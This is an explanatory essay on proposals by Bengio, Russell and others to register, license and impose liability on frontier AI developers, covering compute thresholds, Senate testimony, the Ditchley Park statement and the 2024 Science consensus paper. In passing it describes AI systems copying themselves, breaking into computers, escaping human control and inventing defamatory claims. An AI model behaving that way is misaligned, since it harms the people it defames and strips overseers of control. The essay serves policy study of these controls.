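# Registration, licensing and liability for frontier AI: what senior scientists have proposed and what became of it

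## What are registration, licensing and liability?

Registration, licensing and liability are legal tools for controlling dangerous products and activities. Registration requires the maker of a product to tell the government that it exists. Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator permits it. Liability requires whoever causes harm to pay for it. Governments already use these tools on medicines, chemicals, aircraft and cars. Since 2023, a group of senior computer scientists has asked governments to use all three on frontier AI, meaning the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

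Registration, licensing and liability all address the same problem. A company that finishes a powerful model ahead of its rivals keeps the revenue, but if the model then helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, much of the loss falls on people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper that *Science* published in May 2024, that companies may cut corners on safety to get ahead while "leaving society to deal with the consequences". Customers can bargain with the developer over who pays if something goes wrong, but bystanders can't because they have no contract with it. For this reason, the legal scholars Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, think the case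 for legal liability is strongest where third parties get hurt.

### Why laws count computation

A law on frontier AI has to say which models it covers, ideally in a way that a company can check before it starts training one. The usual definitions don't allow that check. Bengio and colleagues define the frontier as "the few most powerful systems", which ranks systems against each other. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. This definition ties the rule to its purpose, but somebody has to judge how dangerous a model might be before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Some of the paper's 24 authors preferred to define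 the frontier by the attempt to build new and broad capabilities.

Legislators have mostly settled on counting computation instead. "Training compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 of the chips would need a year to reach 10²⁶, the threshold that American rules have tended to use.

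Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a measure on practical grounds. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training begins, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without learning trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

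The thresholds vary. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The state's later statute, *California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA), keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

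Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. First, more models pass it each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 about 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations and 81 will have passed 10²⁶, too many for either threshold to single out a small frontier group. Second, a model below the threshold can be more capable than its training compute suggests, because developers now get better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer before it replies. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the illustration of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but may need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or tries many times. Training compute can still serve the purpose Heim and Koessler gave it. They called it a crude proxy for risk and wanted it only as a first filter, to decide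 which models deserve a closer look. Ansari, writing two years later, still accepts it as a pre-screen.

Another solution is to stop sorting models altogether. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers, whatever models they build. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test.

### A number plate, a drug approval and a crash

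A car's number plate is a form of registration. It lets the authorities find whoever is responsible for the car, but doesn't certify that the brakes work. Licensing is stricter. A company may not sell a new drug, for example, until a regulator has reviewed the test results and approved it. Liability applies after harm has occurred, as when a court decides whether a driver who hit a cyclist must pay damages.

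| | Who acts | When | Who must prove what | What the state must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (the number plate) | The developer files set facts with an agency | Before harm, usually before release | Nobody proves safety; the developer answers for the truth of its filing | Which models are over the threshold |
| Licensing (the drug approval) | A regulator grants or refuses permission | Before harm, at training or release | The developer must show that it meets the safety standard | What counts as safe enough, and how to test for it |
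| Liability (the crash) | The injured party sues and a court decides | After harm | The injured party must show that the developer caused the harm and, usually, was careless | Very little; the court learns the facts of the case |

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The filing would be confidential, and the model would stay with the company. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. In *AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) added safety test results and a description of security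 measures, and asked developers to confirm or update their entries twice a year. They insisted that a registry should contain no licensing requirements or mandatory standards.

Even so, the difference between registration and licensing is smaller than it looks. Hadfield and colleagues would punish deceptive filings with at least removal from the register, which amounts to a ban if using an unregistered model is illegal. Their scheme stays short of licensing because the official checks only whether the filing is adequate and honest, not whether the model is safe enough to release. Existing schemes can combine elements of both. McKernon and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, as an example of a registry. Anderljung and colleagues cite it as a precedent for approving risky work during development. Both uses are fair because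 the laboratories register and also undergo security checks and inspections.

Licensing, which requires a company to get permission before it acts, is much more demanding for everybody. Anderljung and colleagues point to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already work this way. They would reserve licensing for AI activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules can't handle, and in 2023 they thought that licensing the systems of the day might be excessive. Licensing also changes who loses when the evidence is unclear, since the developer has to wait for permission, whereas in a lawsuit the victim's claim fails.

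### Acting before harm or after it

The choice between setting rules in advance and making parties pay for harm afterwards is much older than AI. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell argued that it depends on four things: whether the authorities or the private party knows more about the risk, whether that party could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run. He saw better private knowledge as a reason for liability, and inability to pay or a low chance of a lawsuit as reasons for rules in advance.

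Frontier AI gives a mixed result on this test. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but the worst harms the scientists have in mind could cost more than any company owns.

Weil and Arnold put most weight on the first point. They argue that rules set in advance require officials to name the right precautions now, when best practice hardly exists and experts disagree about the size of the danger. Under liability, the company chooses its own precautions and pays more if the harm is greater, and a court makes the hard judgements later with a fuller record. They compare liability to a carbon price, but one charged after the harm occurs, because nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it in advance.

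Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look for dangers in their own models and not to disclose any they find. Because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own inadequate and in some respects perverse, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check developers' work beforehand.

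This is a serious problem for relying on liability alone, but Weil and Arnold don't quite do that. They also favour disclosure and outside testing, partly because better information makes lawsuits and contracts work better. So the disagreement is largely over which tool to rely on most. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and lawsuits are uncertain. That theoretical result, which is about accidents in general, supports using both for AI but doesn't show how much to rely on each.

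### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Liability rules vary greatly in severity. Suppose an intruder uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer.

Under negligence, the hospital wins only if it shows that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the damage. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty of care, even without a contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that a frontier developer can breach it in building, storing or releasing a system. Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

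Negligence law gives only narrow protection against purely financial or emotional injury, so a consumer defrauded by a badly built AI sales agent might have no claim. Evidence of carelessness is also likely to be in the developer's own files. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a flagrant malfunction alone. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, made a similar point to Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* in August 2026, saying that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may not need to see its data to find fault.

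Under strict liability, a person can be liable for damage however careful they were. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour whose dog gets through the fence and damages your car. The neighbour pays, however well built the fence was. Under this rule, the hospital would still need to show that the model caused the damage, but the developer's precautions would be no defence.

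Many legal scholars have wanted some form of strict liability for AI. Ramakrishnan objects that developers might then hold back useful abilities, because they would pay for the harms their models do to outsiders while collecting only part of the benefits. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Product liability, which is strict in some respects, might cover some cases, but American state courts haven't clearly resolved whether software is a product.

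A safe harbour protects a developer from some liability if it meets a stated standard. If the law made a published safety plan and an outside test sufficient, the developer could defeat all or part of the hospital's claim by showing that it had done both. The advantage is that a company would know in advance what is enough. Weil and Arnold think the drawbacks outweigh this while nobody knows which precautions work, because a protected developer has much less reason to do anything the standard doesn't require. They also note that a developer can already cite good practice in court as evidence of reasonable care. A safe harbour would go further by making compliance with the standard a defence in itself.

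### The scientists and the lawyers

Four names recur in the scientists' appeals. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing won the 2000 Turing Award for work on the theory of computation. All four co-wrote the consensus paper, which has 25 authors.

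Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist then at the University of Toronto, also co-wrote that paper. She had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor known for his work on internet and copyright law, didn't co-write it, but he joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in a 2024 letter supporting SB 1047.

The scientists' expertise is in machine learning, so they speak with authority on what future models might do and on how much a safety test can miss. It does not extend to whether an agency could hire enough competent staff to run a licensing system, or to whether a court should apply negligence or strict liability, a question on which specialists in tort law disagree. Hadfield and Lessig bring legal knowledge to the group, though neither is best known for work on torts.

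## What did senior scientists ask governments for in 2023?

On 25 July 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified on AI regulation before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, thought these commitments were unspecific and unenforceable. He wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws", according to the official record (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

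Both scientists asked for registration and licensing, and both brought up liability. They had thought much harder about the first two.

### Who would need a licence?

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, called "licensing of providers and registration of regulated objects" a prerequisite for effective regulation. The objects would be computing hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. He thought the burden could be light, and used restaurants as an example. An American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, and the government requires training for every employee, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open each year.

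Russell placed this request among urgent measures for existing problems, alongside labels on machine-generated content and a right to know whether one is talking to a machine. He didn't present licensing as the final answer to catastrophic risk, and near the end of his testimony he described licensing authorities as "cumbersome and potentially restrictive". For the long run he preferred computers that run a program only if it carries a proof of safety that the hardware can check. He conceded that switching to such machines would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

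In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) asked for licences to cover people as well as companies. He compared these people to airline pilots and holders of security clearances, whom the authorities select for skill and trustworthiness. Only licensed people and organisations could access the source code and trained models of systems above some threshold of competence. He also asked for registration of advanced AIs trained with more than a specified amount of compute, but didn't propose a number. His testimony links to the registry proposal that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had published earlier that month.

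Licensing of this kind could leave a few corporations in control of a very powerful technology. Bengio saw this danger and proposed requiring a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-interest objectives. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, shared this concern, but neither he nor Bengio worked out how a regulator would choose those organisations or enforce the requirement.

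Bengio went further than Russell in other respects. He wanted independent audits, criminal-law limits or prohibitions on systems with dangerous capabilities, and more scrutiny than governments apply to drugs, transport or nuclear power. He also suggested strict requirements or bans for highly advanced AIs built with methods that risk giving them their own goals, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. His example of such a method was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. OpenAI already used a form of it to train ChatGPT, so the scope of such a rule would have depended heavily on how legislators defined "highly advanced".

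### Proving safety without a standard

Russell admitted that "we do not know how to write down a useful safety criterion" that would bar only the systems posing an existential risk. Nor could anyone identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to such systems. Health inspectors know what a clean kitchen looks like, and nuclear regulators can approve a standard reactor design with known safety properties, but AI had no equivalent of either.

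He still thought the provider should have to show that its system was safe, and if it couldn't, "so be it". The rules for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and, he added, sandwiches follow the same principle that a product must meet specified safety criteria before anyone may sell it.

This reply settles who should lose when the evidence is missing, but it doesn't supply criteria for approving a model. Without them, a regulator could end up refusing everything or approving everything. Amodei was worried about the latter. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, some of them run by third parties and by the government's national security experts. This requirement would amount to a licence if somebody had the power to fail a model, although he didn't use the word. But he told the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that the science of testing was in its infancy and that, if nobody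 could measure the risks, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

Russell got round the problem of defining "safe" by listing some behaviours that are plainly unacceptable. A system shouldn't copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people or help terrorists build biological weapons. A system that did any of these would have to come off the market at once, and its provider might also pay a fine. Providers would have to build in a working way to shut down the system and every copy of it. He made clear that a system could meet all these requirements and still do harm.

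At the hearing he said he expected withdrawal from the market to work because it would give companies a strong reason to spend their own money on understanding how their systems work. A company might go out of business if it had to keep its product off the market until it could show that the fault would never recur. He said no government agency could match the money going into artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people at everything), which he put at roughly $10 billion a month for start-ups alone.

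This is a good argument about incentives, but the demand is much heavier than the restaurant comparison suggests. Russell described in his testimony how ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment finding against an American law professor and a bribery conviction against an Australian mayor. Read literally, his rule on defamation would have taken ChatGPT, the world's best-known chatbot, off the market in 2023. He expected developers to object that language models have no notion of truth, and told the senators that this was "no excuse".

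### Liability at the hearing

Bengio's written testimony mentions liability in a parenthesis, as one of the incentives that might make developers careful. He gave it more weight in person, asking the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee for "liability incentives that bolster safety" together with licences, duties to evaluate and reduce harm, and independent audits. Later he said that regulation and liability would "help a lot", and that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He referred to "my calculations" but didn't show any, so the figure is better read as a sign of how strongly he believed this. He also warned that the risk would not fall to zero, because some bad actors would ignore the rules.

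Russell raised liability only near the end, while discussing open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. He argued that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb with it, the company would bear some of the liability, even if the packet carried a warning about how much to keep in one place. He said it wasn't completely clear where liability for AI should lie, but that the open-source community had to start thinking about whether it should be liable for releasing things "ripe for misuse".

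The uranium example deals with a hard case for liability, in which a criminal, rather than the supplier, directly causes the harm. But it is probably a better argument for licensing, because few people would want to let supermarkets sell uranium and rely on the courts to deal with the damage afterwards.

Blumenthal made the clearest argument for lawsuits. He said that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and that a private right of action, which lets injured people sue for themselves, is a good check on this. He acknowledged that the witnesses weren't lawyers, asked for their support anyway, and noted "nodding heads" for the record. But neither scientist told the senators whether he wanted negligence or strict liability, or discussed what would happen if a company couldn't pay.

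### The Ditchley Park statement

In October 2023, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, brought Chinese and Western scientists together at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the meeting's joint statement, also known as the IDAIS-Oxford statement, in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories. They include Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written the registry proposal in July, but not Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the consensus paper that Bengio and colleagues first posted in October.

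The signatories wanted governments to require anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a set capability threshold to register it, so that governments could see risks they were missing. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Frontier developers would undergo independent audits of their security and their models' safety, and would give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave.

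Asking for predictions is a clever addition because an official can compare them with what the system later does. If the predictions keep failing, the developer doesn't understand its own model, whatever its safety documents contain.

The statement's capability threshold is closer to what the signatories cared about than the training compute threshold Bengio had proposed in July, but capability is much harder to judge in advance. The duty to register was supposed to cover creation as well as sale and use, so a developer would need to know before creating a model whether it would cross the threshold. The statement doesn't explain how.

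Registration would also extend to open-source copies and derivatives. This is logical, since a copy can do whatever the original can, but it means that anyone who downloaded a powerful enough model and adapted it at home would have to register. The rule would also be hard to enforce. Amodei had told the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that a company running its own model can cut off a user or change what the model will do, but loses both powers once it releases the model in an uncontrolled way. Russell had himself written in July that policing the spread of software seemed essentially impossible.

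The most demanding part of the statement is its call for "red lines", limits that no AI system may cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross the lines, before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. The signatories called on governments to define these lines and didn't list any themselves.

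The English version of the statement leaves open what happens if the regulator isn't satisfied. The Chinese version is firmer and requires developers to prove to the regulator that their systems won't cross the red lines, "in order to obtain the regulator's approval" (以获得监管机构的批准). This amounts to a licence, though neither version uses the word.

Two of the organisers read it this way. In the announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Bengio called on developers to demonstrate the safety of their approach "before training and deploying" their systems. Russell added that if they can't, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

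Neither version of the statement mentions liability, and the signatories gave no reason for leaving it out. An international group may have found it easier to agree on what regulators should do than on who could sue whom under different countries' laws, but that is a guess. The signatories did ask leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

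### The burden of proof

Bengio and Russell returned to the Senate on 6 December 2023 for a forum on AI risk. By then, their main request was that developers bear the burden of proving their systems safe. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) proposed that a potentially dangerous system be considered unsafe until its developer proves otherwise, as new drugs are. The government would be able to stop the development or deployment of advanced models, and would authorise a very powerful system only if the developer showed with scientific evidence that it would be sufficiently safe. A regulator would also hold a secure off-switch.

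Bengio argued for putting the burden on companies because a developer that has to prove safety before it can proceed has a commercial reason to pay for safety research. If officials had to find the faults, the developer could wait for them to look. Russell had made much the same argument about taking products off the market, but Bengio would apply the pressure earlier, before full training. That protects against accidents during training, but it also requires evidence about a system that doesn't fully exist yet.

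Registration would let regulators know which systems to examine. Bengio again wanted to base the threshold on compute and adjust it as AI became more efficient and people understood its safety better. He welcomed the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as a first step, but pointed out that the order imposed no controls. He thought a regulator should decide whether a company could make a powerful frontier model open source, because after release nobody would know where all the copies were.

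Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, likewise reduced his case to the "one basic principle" that, before release, developers should demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. He considered "safe" too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal test, so he asked developers to prove that their systems would not copy themselves, infiltrate other computers, reveal classified information relevant to national security or defame real people.

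Russell also proposed requiring each copy of an open-source model to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. This seems unlikely to work against anyone determined to avoid it. He noted in the same statement that users could easily remove the safety training from open-source models, and someone who can do that can probably also delete the code that registers the copy.

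Neither man mentioned liability in December. The penalties Russell listed were fines and removal from the market, which a regulator would impose without any role for victims.

### What the senators took up

Blumenthal and Hawley had published their own one-page framework for a future law in early September, between the hearing and the Ditchley meeting. According to the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would help keep its staff independent of the industry.

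To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The framework sets no standard for the test results. This makes it easier to administer than what Bengio and Russell wanted, since an official can check that a testing programme exists without knowing how to recognise a safe model. It is also less strict, because a company could in principle run every test, get alarming results and still meet the stated conditions.

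The senators were much more specific about liability than the scientists. They proposed that their oversight body could act against AI companies, and victims could sue, when a model breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognise. Congress would also clarify that AI isn't protected by Section 230, the law that shields social media companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. The senators' examples were current problems, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference. They didn't mention catastrophic accidents or say whether a careful company would have to pay.

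The framework was the first legislative proposal to reflect the scientists' requests, but the plan was already taking shape when Bengio and Russell gave it scientific backing. In his opening remarks on 25 July, before any witness spoke, Blumenthal named a licensing regime as part of an emerging consensus and credited earlier hearings too. He and Hawley had also introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230.

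Senator Blumenthal said on 12 September 2023 that he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) still listed the plan as proposed but not enacted. Blumenthal and Senator Hawley tried again with a bill in September 2025. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, it would make developers submit advanced systems for government testing before deployment.

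The table lists what each document asked for. "In substance" means that the document asked for a regulator's approval but didn't call it a licence.

| Who and when | Registration | Licensing | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, July 2023 | Yes, for hardware, software and perhaps large training runs | Yes, for providers; systems must also meet safety criteria before sale | Only in spoken remarks, and unsure who should bear it |
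| Bengio, July 2023 | Yes, above a set amount of training compute | Yes, for companies and people with access to highly capable systems | Yes, as an incentive, with no rule specified |
| Blumenthal and Hawley (Office of Senator Blumenthal), September 2023 | Yes, for developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models in high-risk uses | Yes, if the developer maintains testing and risk programmes | Yes, through the oversight body and private lawsuits |
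| Ditchley Park signatories (Center for Human-Compatible AI), October 2023 | Yes, above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | In substance, and explicitly as "approval" in Chinese | No |
| Bengio, December 2023 | Yes, above a compute threshold | In substance, with authorisation only after proof of safety | No |
| Russell, December 2023 | Only for open-source copies, which would register themselves | In substance, with proof to regulators before release | No, only fines and removal from the market |

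## What does the 2024 consensus paper recommend?

On 24 October 2023, a week before the Ditchley Park statement came out, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 21 others posted a short paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. It set out the dangers they saw in advanced AI and what governments should do about them. They then revised the paper, added the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell as a 25th author, and published it in *Science* on 20 May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. An international summit on AI safety opened in Seoul the next day.

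"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, recommends introducing registration and liability straight away. Licensing would wait for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as ones that could get round human control, and until then governments would only have to "be prepared to license" them. Bengio and Russell had asked the Senate for more than that on licensing, but the paper, unlike their testimony, explains how the remedies could work together.

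### Registration now, licensing later

The *Science* version recommends that regulators require developers to register key information about frontier systems and their data sets throughout each system's life. Regulators would also require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and monitor how companies use supercomputers. These measures would support the register because an employee could report an unregistered model, or monitoring could reveal the computing power it used.

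The authors didn't think filings were enough. They also wanted outside auditors to have deep access to a model from the start of its development, so that the auditors could check whether it had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help, breaking into computer systems or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

The paper recommends stronger government powers over exceptionally capable systems. Until adequate protections exist, governments should be ready to license these systems, halt their development, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, control who has access to them, and require security that would keep out hackers working for a foreign state.

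Asking governments to "be prepared" is a serious demand, because a licensing authority needs a statute, a budget and staff who can judge technical evidence, and a government can't assemble these in the week a company finishes a dangerous model. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines.

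Bengio himself was less patient. Around the time of the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, he told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that a company should get a licence only if it convinced independent scientists working for the government that its system was safe, and should lose the licence for bad behaviour. The wording in *Science* may be conditional because 25 people had to agree on it.

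### Rules that switch on

People who disagree about how fast AI will improve usually disagree about how strictly to regulate it. To address this, the 2024 consensus paper recommends passing requirements now that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict rules would apply soon if progress is rapid, and the requirements would relax if it slows.

For example, a law could require a developer to protect its model against theft by a foreign state once the model can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. People who expect such a model next year would get the protection in time, and those who don't expect it until 2050 would give up very little by supporting the law today. This is an advantage over a compute threshold, which applies to a model because it was expensive to train, whether or not it can do anything dangerous.

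The trigger works only if someone notices that a model has reached the milestone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that developers discover some abilities only during training, or well after release, so a trigger could operate too late. Developers would also have a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring stricter rules. Ramakrishnan makes the same complaint about liability. Giving outside auditors early access is a sensible response to both problems, but Bengio and colleagues left regulators to choose the milestones and the tests.

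As a stopgap, the 2024 consensus paper asks companies to publish "if-then" commitments, stating in advance what they will do if they find a particular dangerous ability in one of their models. At the Seoul summit, sixteen leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*).

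Companies' published safety policies differ substantially. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, rather than concentrating only on catastrophes. xAI and Magic rely much more than most on numerical benchmarks. The same ability could therefore trigger precautions at one company but not at another, which is a good reason to put the triggers in law.

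### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within set limits. Other industries already use them. The *Science* paper cites guidance on safety cases for European air navigation, American infusion pumps (which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream) and British military equipment.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that knows a lot of biology. Its safety case might go as follows:

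1. The company names a hazard, such as the model helping an untrained person make a dangerous virus.
2. It claims that the risk of this is below the limit the government has set.
3. It breaks the claim into parts. The model refuses such requests, users can't trick it into answering, and the company's monitoring catches anyone who gets through.
4. It gives evidence for each part, such as the results of paying skilled people to try to defeat the refusals.
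5. Government experts and outside auditors look for holes in the argument and run their own tests.

The claims have to be falsifiable, meaning evidence could prove them wrong. "Users can't trick the model into answering" qualifies, unlike "We take biosecurity seriously", because one successful trick would disprove it.

The paper gives two reasons for putting the burden of proof on developers. Existing tests can easily miss problems, so a model that passes them may still be dangerous. Governments may also be unable to build the necessary expertise quickly, whereas developers already know their own systems well. The burden would be light for a weak model, since a system that can't do much is easy to show to be safe.

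A safety case is more practical than what Russell asked for in December 2023, when he wanted developers to prove that their systems would never do certain things, because it only has to show that the risk is acceptably low. Russell admitted that nobody could write down a useful safety criterion. Safety cases partly avoid this problem because each developer makes an argument suited to its own system. But the government still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the paper doesn't give a figure.

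Regulators would still need expert officials if the burden of proof moved to developers. An agency that can't test a model properly may also miss the weak step in a long technical argument by the model's developers. In a survey by Uuk and colleagues, some experts feared that safety cases would become a "box-checking exercise", and several expected companies to hide important details by calling them proprietary.

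### Liability for harm and for false claims

The paper recommends that regulators hold frontier developers and owners legally accountable for harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". This wording is close to the legal standard of negligence, so a careful developer would not have to pay damages.

The *Science* version adds that these harms include ones that foreseeably follow from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict. Developers often don't know why a model did something, so after an accident a company could say that nobody could have foreseen it. The addition addresses that defence, since releasing a powerful and unpredictable system can itself be the foreseeable danger. Courts would still have to decide what counts as foreseeable.

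Regulators would learn that a model exists through registration, and its capabilities would determine which rules apply. The developer would put its safety claims on record in a safety case. Governments would also hold the developer liable if those claims later turned out to be false, giving it a financial reason to make sure they are true.

A safety case could greatly help anyone trying to sue after being harmed, because it would give them a dated statement of what the company had tested and what it believed. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing and safety measures at many AI companies makes it hard to verify safety claims and to establish liability after harm.

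The paper doesn't explain what should happen to a company that makes a careful, honest safety claim and turns out to be wrong. If companies are liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, it might owe nothing. If they are liable whenever a safety claim proves false, it would have to pay despite its care, which is much closer to strict liability. It would then have a reason to claim as little as the regulator would accept. Legislators who based a law on the paper would have to choose between these readings.

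### From preprint to *Science*

| | Preprint, October 2023 | *Science*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Models | Key information on frontier systems and their data sets, throughout their life |
| Access for testing | Regulators, before deployment | Outside auditors, from the start of development |
| Role of capabilities | Safety standards depend on them | Requirements also switch on automatically at set milestones |
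| Burden of proof | No proposal | On developers, who make safety cases |
| Liability | For harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent | The same test, extended to unpredictable systems, plus liability for false safety claims |
| Licensing | Governments must be prepared to license exceptionally capable future systems | The same |

Most of the changes made the proposals stricter or more precise. Safety cases were the largest addition. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, had co-written a report on safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024, and the *Science* version cites it.

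Liability is the only area where the paper's recommendations might seem to have weakened between versions. In October 2023, Insurance Journal quoted the paper as saying that governments should "mandate that companies are legally liable" for foreseeable and preventable harms. The *Science* version asks regulators to clarify developers' responsibilities under existing liability frameworks, which looks like a move from making new law to explaining existing law.

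But the sentence that Insurance Journal quoted isn't in the preprint. It may come from press material or from a separate policy supplement that the Center for Human-Compatible AI mentioned in its notice of the paper. In the preprint, the authors asked regulators to "hold frontier AI developers and owners legally accountable". They kept that request in *Science* and added the reference to existing law in front of it.

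So the retreat was small, though the new wording does suggest that the authors expected existing law to handle much of the liability, and they didn't ask legislatures for a new right to sue. That is reasonable if ordinary negligence law already covers AI developers, as Ramakrishnan thinks it does in the United States. But relying on negligence law would do little for victims whose losses are purely financial.

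### Whose consensus?

The paper's 25 authors reached the consensus among themselves and did not poll other researchers. In the abstract, they acknowledge "a lack of consensus" about how exactly extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. A group can agree on a policy while the wider field remains divided, but a reader who sees only the words "consensus paper" could easily think that AI scientists in general support licensing.

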